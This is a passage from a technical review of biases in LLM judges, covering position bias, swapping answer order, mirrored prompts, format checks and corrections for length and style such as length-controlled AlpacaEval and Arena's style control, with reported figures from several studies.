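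Some mismatches come from randomness rather than position bias. The judges ran at their default temperatures, so some verdicts would have differed on a repeat run in the same order. Feng and colleagues ran two judges ten times and found that their overall scores hardly moved, but an average over 9,750 pairs can stay the same while many individual verdicts change.

The human figures aren't directly comparable either, because a different graduate student judged each order of a pair. The 33.2% therefore includes ordinary disagreement between people.

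When the judges wrote a list of criteria for each question before comparing answers, and used it for all 15 pairs, mismatches fell by 16.1% relative to their earlier level. Feng and colleagues attribute the earlier mismatches to "situational preference", in which a judge applies different criteria to different pairs. That is plausible, and writing the criteria adds little computation because the judge does it only once per question. However, the list may also have helped the judges distinguish better answers from worse ones, which would reduce the effect of order even if their criteria had never varied.

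### When swapping improves agreement with people

Consistency is useful only if it leads to better verdicts. Soumik compared several strategies on 400 MT-Bench pairs and on 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other looks more attractive. When swapping the answers changed the verdict, he recorded a tie. These are the percentages of verdicts that matched the human label:

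| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | MT-Bench, both orders with rubric and reasoning | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 |

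On MT-Bench, swapping alone helped every judge a little. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained the most, 4.7 points, but this gain was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the study's 20 comparisons. On LLMBar, swapping made every judge worse, and Soumik advises against it for such data.

How he scored ties explains the opposite results. People called a tie on 24% of the MT-Bench pairs, but four of the five judges did so on only 3% to 4% when they saw each pair in one order. Turning contradictory verdicts into ties raised the judges' tie rates to between 13% and 21%, and some of these new ties matched human ones. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so every tie counts as an error. Apart from random variation, a judge that always names a winner can't gain from the tie rule on LLMBar, because the rule can only turn correct verdicts into wrong ones.

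If a tie counted as half right, the score from judging in both orders would equal the judge's average accuracy across the two orders, and most of the apparent harm would probably disappear. The LLMBar results are therefore a reason to avoid the tie rule when one answer must be better, not a reason to avoid judging in both orders.

The largest gain on MT-Bench was 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4, and it held after the correction. But this strategy combined judging in both orders with a five-criterion rubric and step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning alone gained 7.3 points, and swapping alone gained only 0.8. Soumik reports no test of the combined prompt in a single order, so it is unknown how much the second order contributed to the 11.5 points.

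The two changes may complement each other. With the basic prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 called a tie on 98 pairs, compared with 97 for the human graders, but it agreed with the human labels only 58% of the time, so many of its ties must have been on the wrong pairs. Reasoning reduced its ties to 14, and adding the rubric and judging in both orders brought them back up to 50.

### What a flip says about the judge's preference

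Recording a flip as a tie treats the judge as indifferent between the answers. In the additive model, a flip shows only that the content advantage is smaller than the slot offset, which implies near indifference only if the offset is small. Claude Haiku 4.5's estimated offset on the SummEval summaries amounts to odds of about 110 to one, so even a 99% preference for one summary, or odds of 99 to one, could be recorded as a tie.

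*Tampered ML*, the benchmark of experiment designs with one planted flaw, offers some evidence that judges can identify a flaw even when their verdicts change with the order. Ebadian and colleagues took 8,781 cases in which 19 models had picked the sound design in only one order, and used another model to check the explanation given for the correct verdict. In 85.5% of cases, the explanation identified the changed element, what it had been changed to and why that was a flaw. In nearly all the others, it criticised the right element for a different reason.

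This partly answers the objection that a model which picked the first design for no good reason would still mention the only edit, because the model would also have to find the correct reason why the edit was harmful. But a capable model can often find a good argument for whichever side it has chosen. In one example, a model criticised excluding failed runs when the sound design came first and praised it when the sound design came second. Ebadian and colleagues checked only the explanations for correct verdicts, so it isn't clear how often the models argued both sides.

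A judge may find the flaw in an answer in only one order, and the user then needs a way to tell which verdict is right. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested four small open models on JudgeBench. When the verdict stayed the same after a swap, the judges were right 60% to 69% of the time. When it flipped, the verdict from the original order was right 47% to 51% of the time. For these judges, a flip was a good warning that the verdict was unreliable, and the original order's verdict was then about as accurate as a coin toss.

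A tie is therefore a reasonable label when only the verdicts are available and a tie is acceptable. When someone has to pick a winner, averaging probabilities or scores across the two orders keeps information that the tie rule discards. Another option is to examine the flipped pairs more closely. Ebadian and colleagues found that models more often got both orders right when they also received separate critiques of each design, although the study didn't try this on flipped pairs alone.

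Scoring each answer separately removes the effect of order but lowers accuracy. Every model was 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate when it scored designs one at a time than when it compared the same designs. Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate at separate scoring, at 68.8%. Opus 4.6, which had the strongest position bias, lost the least accuracy, presumably because separate scoring removed the bias that had made its comparisons less accurate.

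### Reducing the cost of the second judgment

Judging in both orders doubles the number of calls to the judge. A full run of SAGE takes 19,500 judgments, and Feng and colleagues put the cost at under $7 with a model priced at $0.15 per million input tokens. At $5 per million, the input for the hard version would cost about $190, half of it for the reversed orders. If the judge supplies a reward for training, the expense recurs at every training step.

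Most verdicts don't flip when the order is reversed, so the second judgment often only confirms the first. Shaik and colleagues tried to predict flips from a single order. They recorded the model's activations just before it wrote its verdict and trained a linear probe on them, which gives each activation a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability of a flip. They used the reversed order only to determine whether the verdict had flipped.

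The researchers measured the probe's accuracy by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen flipping pair a higher risk than a randomly chosen stable one. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect prediction would score 1. On JudgeBench, the probe scored from 0.62 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.85 for Qwen3 8B. Without further training, it scored 0.69 to 0.85 on MT-Bench. When the researchers repeated 100 prompts in the same order, no verdict changed, so random variation did not cause the flips.

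For the best judge, Qwen3 8B, a predictor using much simpler information did nearly as well, scoring 0.78. It used the judge's stated confidence, the probabilities of the two labels, the answers' lengths and which slot the judge chose. For Llama 3.1 8B, the predictor scored 0.51, hardly better than guessing.

Shaik and colleagues did not test how many judgments the probe would save, or how many flips it would miss. The probe also requires access to a model's activations, so it can't be used with the commercial models that people often use as judges.

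The additive model suggests that when a judge strongly favours one slot, only verdicts for that slot need a second judgment. If a judge favours the second slot but picks the answer in the first, that answer won despite the bias, and moving it to the second slot can only help it. With two equally good systems and a flip rate of 20%, all in one direction, 60% of the pairs would be judged twice instead of all of them. In the *BayesJudge* data, nearly all of Claude Haiku 4.5's reversals favoured the second slot, so this rule would have missed almost none of them. It would fail for a judge whose flips go both ways.

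Developers can also train the judge to ignore order. *J1* (Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) describes judges trained from Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B by reinforcement learning. The basic reward is 1 for each correct verdict. A second, stricter reward is 1 only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders. A judge that always picks the first slot averages 0.5 under the basic reward and 0 under the stricter one.

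General training for judging is less reliable. Feng and colleagues compared six specialised judges with the models they were built from. Five had fewer mismatched pairs on the hard version of SAGE, and one had more. Skywork-Critic had the lowest share of the six at 44%, compared with 57% for Llama 3.1 8B, the model it was built from. That is still far above the 25% of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no special training for judging.

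### Why style bias survives the swap

Judging a pair in both orders gives each answer the slot bonus once, so averaging the log-odds from the two orders removes that bonus. The average still includes the full style bonus and any bonus a judge gives its own work, because these stay with the same answer in either order. More orders, rotations or random shuffles don't change this. Soumik found that swapping changed his judges' style scores by at most 0.06, which left most of the preference for markdown that four of the five had shown.

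Swapping can make a style bias look like a reliable preference. Suppose two answers are equally good, the slot offset is 0.8, and bullet points add 1 to one answer's log-odds of winning. That answer has log-odds of 1.8 in the first slot and 0.2 in the second, so it wins both times. Without the style bonus, the verdicts would have conflicted and the pair would have been a tie. A judge that always chose the longer answer would have no mismatched pairs in SAGE and perfectly consistent rankings, regardless of the answers' content.

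## Symmetric prompts and format checks

Judging in both orders balances the slots, but the rest of the prompt can still favour one side. If a prompt asks whether the new answer is better than the baseline, the two answers have different roles wherever they stand. Symmetric prompting aims to remove such differences. The term has no single agreed definition and can mean any of these practices:

- describing both candidates in the same words and giving them neutral labels
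- asking a question and its mirror image, such as "Which is better?" and "Which is worse?"
- using a balanced set of wordings and averaging the verdicts.

It is hard to balance a set of prompts fully. In JudgeSense, Bellibatlu and colleagues use ten prompts that compare two texts, and all ten offer the choice as "A or B". Their five prompts about factual accuracy all mention YES before NO. If judges favour the option they read first, the prompts in each set share that bias. Averaging the results won't remove it, because averaging cancels only the shifts that differ between wordings.

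### A mirrored pair of prompts

Suppose a judge checks a single answer. A mirrored pair could look like this:

> Is this answer correct? Reply YES or NO.

> Is this answer incorrect? Reply YES or NO.

A consistent judge outputs YES for one question and NO for the other. If it outputs YES for both, it may favour the word YES regardless of the question. Swapping the order of answers can't reveal this bias because the prompt contains only one answer.

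If the judge's probabilities are available, the two questions also show how large the bias is. Let $\theta$ be the judge's belief that the answer is correct, in log-odds, and $y$ its preference for saying YES. The log-odds of YES are then

$$\theta + y \ \text{ for "correct"}, \qquad -\theta + y \ \text{ for "incorrect"}.$$

If the judge says YES to the first question with 80% probability and to the second with 60%, the log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41. Half their difference gives $\theta = 0.49$, and half their sum gives $y = 0.90$. Without the preference for YES, the judge would call the answer correct with about 62% probability, not 80%.

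Mirrored questions can also expose a bias in pairwise judging that survives a swap. Imagine that answer X is much longer than answer Y, and the judge tends to name X whatever the question, because X stands out. Let this tendency add 1 to the log-odds of naming X. The judge actually considers Y slightly better ($d = -0.5$ for X), and the first slot has an offset of 0.3. These are the log-odds that it names X:

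| Question | X in the first slot | Y in the first slot |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is better? | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Which answer is worse? | 1.8 | 1.2 |

All four values are positive, so the judge most likely names X every time. Someone who only swapped the answers would see X win in both orders and accept it as the better answer. But when asked the mirrored question, the judge also calls X worse in both orders. The values average 0.5 for "better" and 1.5 for "worse". Subtracting the second average from the first and halving the result gives the true preference of −0.5.

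Asking a judge both which answer is better and which is worse doesn't remove an ordinary style bias. A judge biased toward long answers will pick the long one as better and the short one as worse, so its replies never conflict.

A contradiction doesn't always indicate bias either. The judge may overlook the "in" in "incorrect", or it may pay more attention to mistakes when asked which answer is worse. Ahn and Yin (2025) call such contradictions prompt-reverse inconsistency and distinguish them from random variation and the effects of paraphrasing.

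For scores, a symmetric prompt reverses the scale. Padolsey, in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, an essay for the Collective Intelligence Project, reports that judges often treat a higher number as better, even when they are rating something bad. The same text got an average sexism score of 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5, but 3.17 on a scale from A to E, where A meant highly sexist. The second scale both replaced the numbers with letters and put the sexist end first, so either change could have caused the difference.

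### Neutral labels and instructions to ignore order

Padolsey also tested neutral labels. Across eight models, judges chose "Response B" over "Response A" about 61% of the time. Abstract labels such as "ID_123" reduced the bias by 4 to 7 percentage points. That would leave roughly one to two thirds of it, so labels are only part of the cause. Even changing "Response A" to "(A)" could shift the preference by 5 to 10 points.

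Telling the judge to avoid position bias takes less computation than judging twice, but it can backfire. With the labels (A) and (B), this instruction made judges choose the second option over 5 percentage points more often. In another set-up that had been more balanced, judges chose A only 26.6% of the time after Padolsey added the instruction. The essay doesn't give the earlier share or the number of comparisons for this set-up, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The instruction may have acted as a warning against the first option, causing the judges to overcorrect. With other labels, the same instruction had different effects.

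A larger set of results comes from pairwiseLLM's *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, the documentation for a software package that compares pieces of writing. Its test material is 20 short texts, from very poor to excellent, which form 190 pairs. Eleven models judged every pair in both orders, some of them with and without reasoning, which makes 15 set-ups. These averages over the 15 set-ups follow from the published results:

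| Main instruction in the prompt | Average flip rate | Average share for the first slot |
|---|---|---|
| Argue for each text, then decide | 11.1% | 47.6% |
| Imagine the texts in the other order | 10.6% | 47.3% |
| Assess each text separately, then compare | 10.7% | 45.9% |
| Short prompt, noting that the order is random | 10.7% | 46.3% |
| Choose the text with the fewest faults | 13.0% | 46.7% |

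The elaborate instructions worked no better on average than the short prompt. All five prompts include an instruction to disregard order, so the results can't show whether that instruction helps. It isn't sufficient, judging by these results and by GPT-4's contradictory verdicts in 2023 on the question about Japanese etiquette.

With the prompt about faults, the judge still has to name the better text, so the prompt isn't a mirrored question, though it resembles one. Its higher flip rate comes mostly from DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, whose rates rose from 7% and 6% with the short prompt to 19% and 21%. Their flips were split fairly evenly between the slots, so the cause is probably a harder task rather than a new preference for one slot.

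pairwiseLLM recommends prompts for which the share of verdicts for the first slot doesn't differ significantly from one half. That test can miss a clear bias. With the short prompt and no reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first slot 46.8% of the time, and chance alone would produce a deviation that large in 24% of cases. But only 12 of the 190 pairs flipped, and all 12 flips favoured the second slot. If both directions were equally likely, all 12 would agree only about once in 2,000 tries.

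The test misses this because it counts the other 178 pairs as evidence of balance, although they contain no information about the direction of the bias. GPT-4.1 also passed with the prompt for separate assessment, even though all 16 of its flips favoured the second slot. A better test would count only the flipped pairs and check whether they favour one slot.

### Checks before the run

A format check finds errors in the set-up that would otherwise look like properties of the judge. Before the run, three things need checking:

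1. Every wording should allow the same set of answers.
2. Each answer should have the same meaning in every wording (the same polarity), unless the program translates it.
3. The correct answer should be in each slot equally often.

Small differences in a prompt's wording can affect whether a program can read the reply. Some JudgeSense prompts end with "Answer A or B only" and others with "Answer A or B", which leaves room for an explanation. Bellibatlu and colleagues run an automatic audit that compares the allowed answers, checks for reversed polarity, tests whether each prompt names the right criterion and flags near-duplicates. The audit can't establish that two prompts mean the same thing to a careful reader.

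JudgeSense introduced its rule on polarity after an error in its first version, which has been withdrawn. In four of that version's five prompts about factual accuracy, YES meant that the response was accurate. The fifth asked whether the response contained errors, so YES meant that it was inaccurate. The program compared the words without accounting for this reversal, so it counted a judge that answered both questions correctly as inconsistent. Eight of the nine judges had almost exactly the same apparent flip rate, 37%. Such different models are unlikely to share a weakness so precisely, and the uniformity therefore pointed to an error in the benchmark.

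GPT-4o-mini had already checked the prompts for this kind of problem and missed most of it, rejecting only six of the 125 pairs of factuality prompts as not equivalent. Five prompts can form ten pairings, four of which include the reversed prompt, so about 50 of the 125 pairs must have had the error. The published scores fit this estimate. If the other 75 pairs were sound, agreement would be 75/125 = 0.600 before the six rejected pairs were removed and 75/119 = 0.630 afterwards, which are the values reported for nearly all the judges.

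The error also provides some accidental evidence about mirrored questions. When the prompt was reversed, eight judges gave the opposite word in nearly every pair, as they should have. But the data come from a withdrawn benchmark, and the near-perfect agreement suggests that the items were easy.

Bellibatlu and colleagues removed the reversed prompt instead of translating the judges' responses to it, because they consider handling a reversed question a test of comprehension. Removing it makes the judges look more consistent, since reversed questions are among the hardest. Anyone who deliberately uses reversed prompts has to translate the judges' responses, just as a program must match each slot to the right answer after the order is swapped.

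### When the correct answer is always in the same slot

The withdrawn version had a second error. In the tasks that compared two texts, the correct answer always came first. Eight of the nine judges chose A on every item in both tasks, whatever the wording, and received a perfect consistency score of 1.000, as would a program that always printed "A".

The first version offered position bias as one possible explanation. In the current version, judges see every pair in both orders, and none chose A more than 60% of the time. These judges include four of the original nine, so their earlier unanimity must have come mostly from the layout or from easy items.

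Similarly, according to Norman and colleagues, the standard program for loading RewardBench pairs into a judge's prompt always puts the better answer first, in slot A. A judge that favours the first slot will look more accurate than it is, as Llama 3 8B did in the PINE experiments when the better answer always came first.

Cohen's kappa fails in a different way. If the correct label is always A and the judge chooses A in a share $a$ of the pairs, then the observed agreement is $a$. The agreement expected by chance is also $a$, because the other "grader" always says A. So

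$$\kappa = \frac{a - a}{1 - a} = 0$$

for any judge that makes at least one mistake, however good it is. If the judge makes none, kappa is undefined. Norman and colleagues therefore put the better answer in a random slot for each pair, and kappa rose to between 0.616 and 0.898 for their 21 judges. They note that RewardBench's official script for generative judges already randomises the order, so results from that script don't have this problem.

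Prompts can also reveal the correct answer in less obvious ways. While rebuilding JudgeSense, Bellibatlu and colleagues rotated through the pairs of prompts in a fixed order and also alternated correct and incorrect statements. The two patterns lined up, so the pair of prompts alone was enough to identify the right answer. The data had passed every existing check, and the team found the error by asking how well a program could score without understanding the text.

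### Control items and baselines

A program that follows a fixed rule makes a useful baseline. In the current version of JudgeSense, always answering A scores exactly 50% on both comparison tasks. Always choosing the longer text scores 48.2% on relevance and 50.8% on preference. The preference score is close to 50% because JudgeSense uses equal numbers of items in which the longer and the shorter response was better. Without this balancing, the score would have been much higher, since the human annotators preferred the longer response in roughly 70% of usable comparisons.

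A baseline is just as important for scores. On the coherence task, a program that always answers 4 matches the human rating on 34.8% of the summaries. The best of the 25 judges matched it on 45.2%, and only six judges exceeded 40%. So the judges' exact scores contain little more information than a constant answer, although the judges may still rank the summaries well.

How often a judge gives each answer also needs checking, because a judge that always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent under any rewording. None of the JudgeSense judges came close to always giving the same answer.

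Pairs of identical answers can serve as another control, but only if the judge has to name a winner. If the judge can call a tie, as Soumik's could, ties can mask its preference for the first or second position.

At temperature 0, a forced choice between identical answers can show which slot a judge favours, but not by how much. The judge would choose the same slot every time whether the offset was 0.01 or 3 in log-odds. If it sampled from its probabilities instead, it would choose the favoured slot about 50% of the time with the smaller offset and about 95% of the time with the larger one.

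Repeating a prompt measures repeat noise only if the judge runs again each time. Many programs store replies and return the stored one when they receive the same prompt again, which makes the judge look perfectly stable. Norman and colleagues advise running each prompt at least three times with this storage switched off. In one experiment, Bellibatlu and colleagues also verified that the repeated prompts were byte-for-byte identical.

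### Checks after the run

Each reply should then go into one of three groups. A verdict is a reply that the program can match to an allowed answer, and a refusal is one that the provider reports as declined. Any other reply, such as "somewhat coherent" where the prompt asked for a number, is malformed. Converting that phrase to the nearest score would add a guess to the data.

Providers report refusals under different names. A program that checks only for Anthropic's name will not detect refusals from Google's models and may count the missing verdicts as format errors.

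Truncation is harder to notice. The first version of JudgeSense allowed 20 tokens per reply, although DeepSeek R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues warned that some replies might have been cut off mid-reasoning. The program still extracted a verdict from every reply, so counting unreadable replies could not reveal the problem. The published totals imply that R1 produced about 310 tokens per call, so the limit evidently didn't cover everything the model wrote. It is unclear how many verdicts were affected. Many providers return the reason each reply ended, which would have settled the question. The current version allows 1,024 tokens.

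A format check should also count the verdicts in each batched reply. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent 50 items in one prompt, one reply was eight verdicts short. They rejected it and sent the batch again, because a missing verdict can shift every later one to the wrong text.

The log should also record which model produced each reply. The withdrawn version lists one judge as Mistral 7B but gives the identifier for Mistral Small, a different model.

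### Why dropping unreadable verdicts can bias the results

Deleting replies that a program can't read is safe only if the failures are unrelated to the verdict or the wording. Suppose a judge prefers A on 50 items and B on 50, but adds an explanation to most of its votes for A, so the program can't read 40 of them. The remaining verdicts are 10 for A and 50 for B, and a balanced judge appears to favour B 83% of the time.

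Something similar may have happened to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the preference task in JudgeSense. It gave malformed replies 43% of the time, and Bellibatlu and colleagues attribute its low share of A verdicts (4.5%) to these failures. That share could otherwise be mistaken for an extreme preference for the second slot. The results would fit a balanced judge whose votes for A were nearly all unreadable, though the published data don't show which votes were lost. The run also stopped after 44 of 260 comparisons because the account ran out of money, and the researchers published no sensitivity score for the model.

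The same model's results on the relevance task, with its passages about COVID-19, are more complete. The model's 1,000 replies divide as follows:

| Outcome | Replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Readable verdict | 583 | 58.3% |
| Refusal | 249 | 24.9% |
| Malformed reply | 168 | 16.8% |

Of the 751 replies in which the judge attempted an answer, 22.4% were malformed. Counting refusals as format errors would raise the failure rate to 41.7%. Refusals and format errors need different remedies, since clearer format instructions are unlikely to stop a model from refusing medical topics. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1% of the same prompts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none.

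Bellibatlu and colleagues leave refusals out of the agreement score, because the judge made no decision, but count a malformed reply as a disagreement. This judge's malformed replies were far more common under one set of wordings, so counting them as disagreements can make a difference in formatting look like sensitivity to wording. Dropping them would leave fewer verdicts from that set than from the other, and perhaps only the easier items.

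Leaving out refusals can also distort the comparison, because the judge's refusals then determine which items count towards its score. The 1,000 replies form 500 pairs, each with the same passages under two wordings, and 130 of these pairs lack at least one verdict because of a refusal. Agreement between wordings would be 0.486 if all 130 pairs had disagreed and 0.746 if all had agreed. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the missing verdicts.

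Bellibatlu and colleagues also worry that a rewording can change whether the judge answers at all. That seems to have been rare here. The 249 refusals affected only 130 pairs, so the judge must have refused both wordings in 119 pairs and only one in the other 11. The refusals depended mainly on the passages, while the malformed replies depended much more on the wording.

The researchers checked whether refusals had distorted the comparison between the three Claude models by recalculating the scores on the 187 of 250 items that all three had answered under both wordings. The sensitivity scores changed by at most 0.008, so refusals had little effect on the comparison.

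The withdrawn version dropped unreadable verdicts and reported that the judge listed as Mistral 7B was the only one that didn't always choose A on the preference task. That result rested on 212 of 375 comparisons. With the other 43% missing, the apparent exception could have come from the judge's preferences, its sensitivity to wording or the program that read its replies.

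## Correcting scores after the verdict

Judging answers in both orders does not remove some biases, such as style bias. One option is to adjust the judge's results without changing the judge, using what researchers know about the answers' style or how often the judge is wrong.

### Subtracting the effect of style

Many leaderboards based on paired comparisons use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength $s$. The log-odds that X beats Y are the difference between their strengths. Style control adds one more term:

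$$\log \frac{P(X \text{ wins})}{P(Y \text{ wins})} = s_X - s_Y + \gamma\,(z_X - z_Y).$$

Here $z$ is a style feature, such as answer length, and $\gamma$ is the bonus for each unit of it. Logistic regression finds the strengths and the bonus that together best fit all the verdicts. Headings, lists and other style features each get their own term.

Suppose X leads Y by 0.5 in log-odds, which gives X a win rate of 62%. If 0.3 of this lead comes from length, removing it leaves 0.2, and the corrected win rate is 55%. The correction doesn't change individual verdicts, so it suits leaderboards better than choosing between two drafts.

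The regression can estimate $\gamma$ only if the length difference between two systems varies from question to question. If X always wrote 200 words more than its rivals, a length bonus and greater strength would have the same effect on the verdicts.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, which is also GPT-4 Turbo, in random order. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that a model could raise its win rate just by writing more. They told several models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible, and calculated the win rates (in percent) with and without a correction for length:

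| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Standard | Standard, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

The correction uses a regression with three terms. For a model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, the log-odds that the model wins are

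$$(\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta L}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta L)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x.$$

The first term is the general difference in strength, and the last allows for instructions that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline. In the middle term, $\Delta L$ is the difference in length. The tanh function levels off, so an answer three standard deviations longer than the baseline's gets hardly more credit than an answer two standard deviations longer. Dubois and colleagues then set $\Delta L$ to zero and average the predicted win rates over all instructions. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

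After the correction, Mixtral's score hardly depends on the instruction about length, but the June 2023 version of GPT-4 still scores 12 points higher when asked for detailed answers than when asked for concise ones. The regression may not have removed all of the length bias, or the concise answers may have left out something useful.

The correction also moved that same version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, up 20 places on the leaderboard. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This comparison covers only 38 models, and the improvement is slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

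A developer could exploit the correction by cutting most answers to a few characters and keeping only the best ones whole. The regression would attribute the losses to the answers' short length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of $\phi_m$ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

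They also tried a simpler correction that averages a model's win rate when its answers are longer than the baseline's and its win rate when they are shorter. This was much easier to exploit, because a handful of good long answers can make up half of the average. The same trick raised the score by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression with the penalty.

### Style control on Arena

The same regression works on human votes. LMSYS (2024), which then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced style control there in August 2024. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang count the tokens, headings, bold passages and lists in each answer. For each feature, they divide the difference between the two answers' counts by the sum of those counts, so answers of 20 and 40 tokens get a value of 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens get 0.02.

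Controlling for these features moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Length had by far the largest effect. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version with terms for emojis and emotional tone, in which the coefficient was 0.238 for length and 0.029 for headings. If these coefficients refer to one standard deviation of each feature, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good one wins 56% of the votes.

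The site, now called Arena, publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control, so readers can see how much the control changes a model's rank. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a competing leaderboard that uses a similar control and also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

Arena has since extended the regression beyond style. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports two new biases in these votes. Users favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias in May 2026. The left-side term plays the same role as the slot offset $b$ in the additive model of position bias, although here the judges are people.

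### When longer answers are better

The main objection to style control is that it can remove real quality. As Li and colleagues point out, a longer answer to a reasoning question may be longer because it explains each step. The regression measures only how much more often longer answers win, so $\gamma$, like the correlations between length and verdict discussed earlier, mixes a bonus for length alone with quality that goes with length. Subtracting the length term removes both. In the example above, length accounted for 0.3 of a lead of 0.5. If 0.2 of that 0.3 came from useful explanations, the fair lead would be 0.4 and the win rate 60%, so the corrected 55% would underrate X.

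An experiment could separate the two parts by changing an answer's length without changing its content. Researchers would randomly choose which answers to pad, measure how much padding alone raises the win rate, and subtract only that amount. Li and colleagues say they want to run randomised trials of this kind for length and markdown.

SciStyleBench, Ji and colleagues' set of rewritten research ideas, can help separate a judge's response to length from its response to content. It includes one version of each idea padded with extra words and another with useful information added. A judge that rewards both equally is responding to length, while one that rewards only the added information is responding to content. The separation isn't perfect, because human annotators found the scientific substance unchanged in 92.5% of the 40 padded versions they checked, not all of them.

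On tasks with known answers, the regression can include a term for whether each answer is correct. Any remaining effect of length is then unrelated to correctness, though it may reflect clearer explanations.

The AlpacaEval results offer some indirect evidence that the correction didn't remove mainly real quality, since it moved the ranking closer to the human votes on Chatbot Arena. However, Chatbot Arena voters also favor long answers. The closer match suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favored them even more than the voters did, but it doesn't show that the whole correction was justified.

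### Remapping the judge's confidence

CalibraEval, a method from 2025, adjusts the judge's confidence in each verdict. According to *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), it shows the judge each pair in both orders and learns a curve that converts the original confidence into a corrected one. If $f(X,Y)$ is the judge's confidence in the first slot when X comes first, the corrected values should satisfy

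$$g(f(X,Y)) + g(f(Y,X)) = 1.$$

Suppose two answers are equally good and the judge gives the first slot 70% in either order. The two values add up to 140% instead of 100%, so the curve must lower 70% to 50%. Because the curve always rises, a pair with higher confidence still has a higher value after the correction. The method needs the judge's confidence in both orders but no human labels, because the two orders supply the target. The same curve applies to every pair, so a concise first answer and a padded one that both get 70% also get the same corrected value.

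CaLLM, the method that the 2026 paper proposes, can treat these two cases differently. It aims for multicalibration, which uses calibration in the statistical sense: the judge's confidence should match how often people prefer the answer, and it should do so within many groups at once. Let $Y$ be 1 if a person prefers the first answer and 0 otherwise. For every group and every range of confidence $I$, the average error should be close to zero:

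$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,Y - f \mid \text{group},\ f \in I\,] \approx 0.$$

For example, a judge may be about 80% confident in the first answer in a group of comparisons where that answer is longer, while people prefer it in only 65% of them. The correction lowers these confidences to about 65%. This can introduce errors in an overlapping group, such as comparisons where the first answer comes from the judge's own model family, so the program keeps checking for groups with errors and correcting them.

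CaLLM doesn't require researchers to name the groups. It converts both answers to embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content and style, and subtracts one from the other. A program then uses this difference and the judge's original confidence to look for patterns in the judge's errors. The judge evaluates each pair only once, but the program needs comparisons that people have already judged.

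The researchers tested CaLLM with Muse Glimmer 30B as the judge, on five datasets of 709 to 73,900 comparisons. For each kind of bias, they measured how far the judge's confidence differed from people's choices in the worst group. CaLLM reduced this gap by a median of about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for the judge's own model family, compared with about 36%, 22% and 31% for the best of the other methods. It also raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points.

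More data helped CaLLM considerably. Its remaining error for position was 13.4% on MT-Bench, the smallest dataset, and 2.8% on the largest, where CalibraEval's was 7.7%. On RewardBench, averaging the confidence over both orders worked better for position than CaLLM did, unless the researchers gave CaLLM the slot each answer had occupied. Giving it information about a known bias reduced the error further in every case, including by about a third on average for length.

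The comparison favours CaLLM because CaLLM learns from human preferences and the content of the answers. It is partly a second judge trained on tens of thousands of votes, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from that training rather than from removing bias. A classifier trained on the same embeddings and votes, but without the judge's verdicts, would be a useful comparison.

Human votes are also the standard that CaLLM is designed to match. If people prefer longer answers, a perfectly multicalibrated judge's scores will favour them to the same degree. Length control instead predicts what the verdict would be if the answers were equally long. This moves its results away from the votes of people who like long answers, so it will do worse in a test against human votes even if it works as intended. CaLLM is the better choice for predicting what users will like, but it can't correct a judge's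 bias towards length or formatting when users have the same bias.

### A joint model of judge, slot and quality

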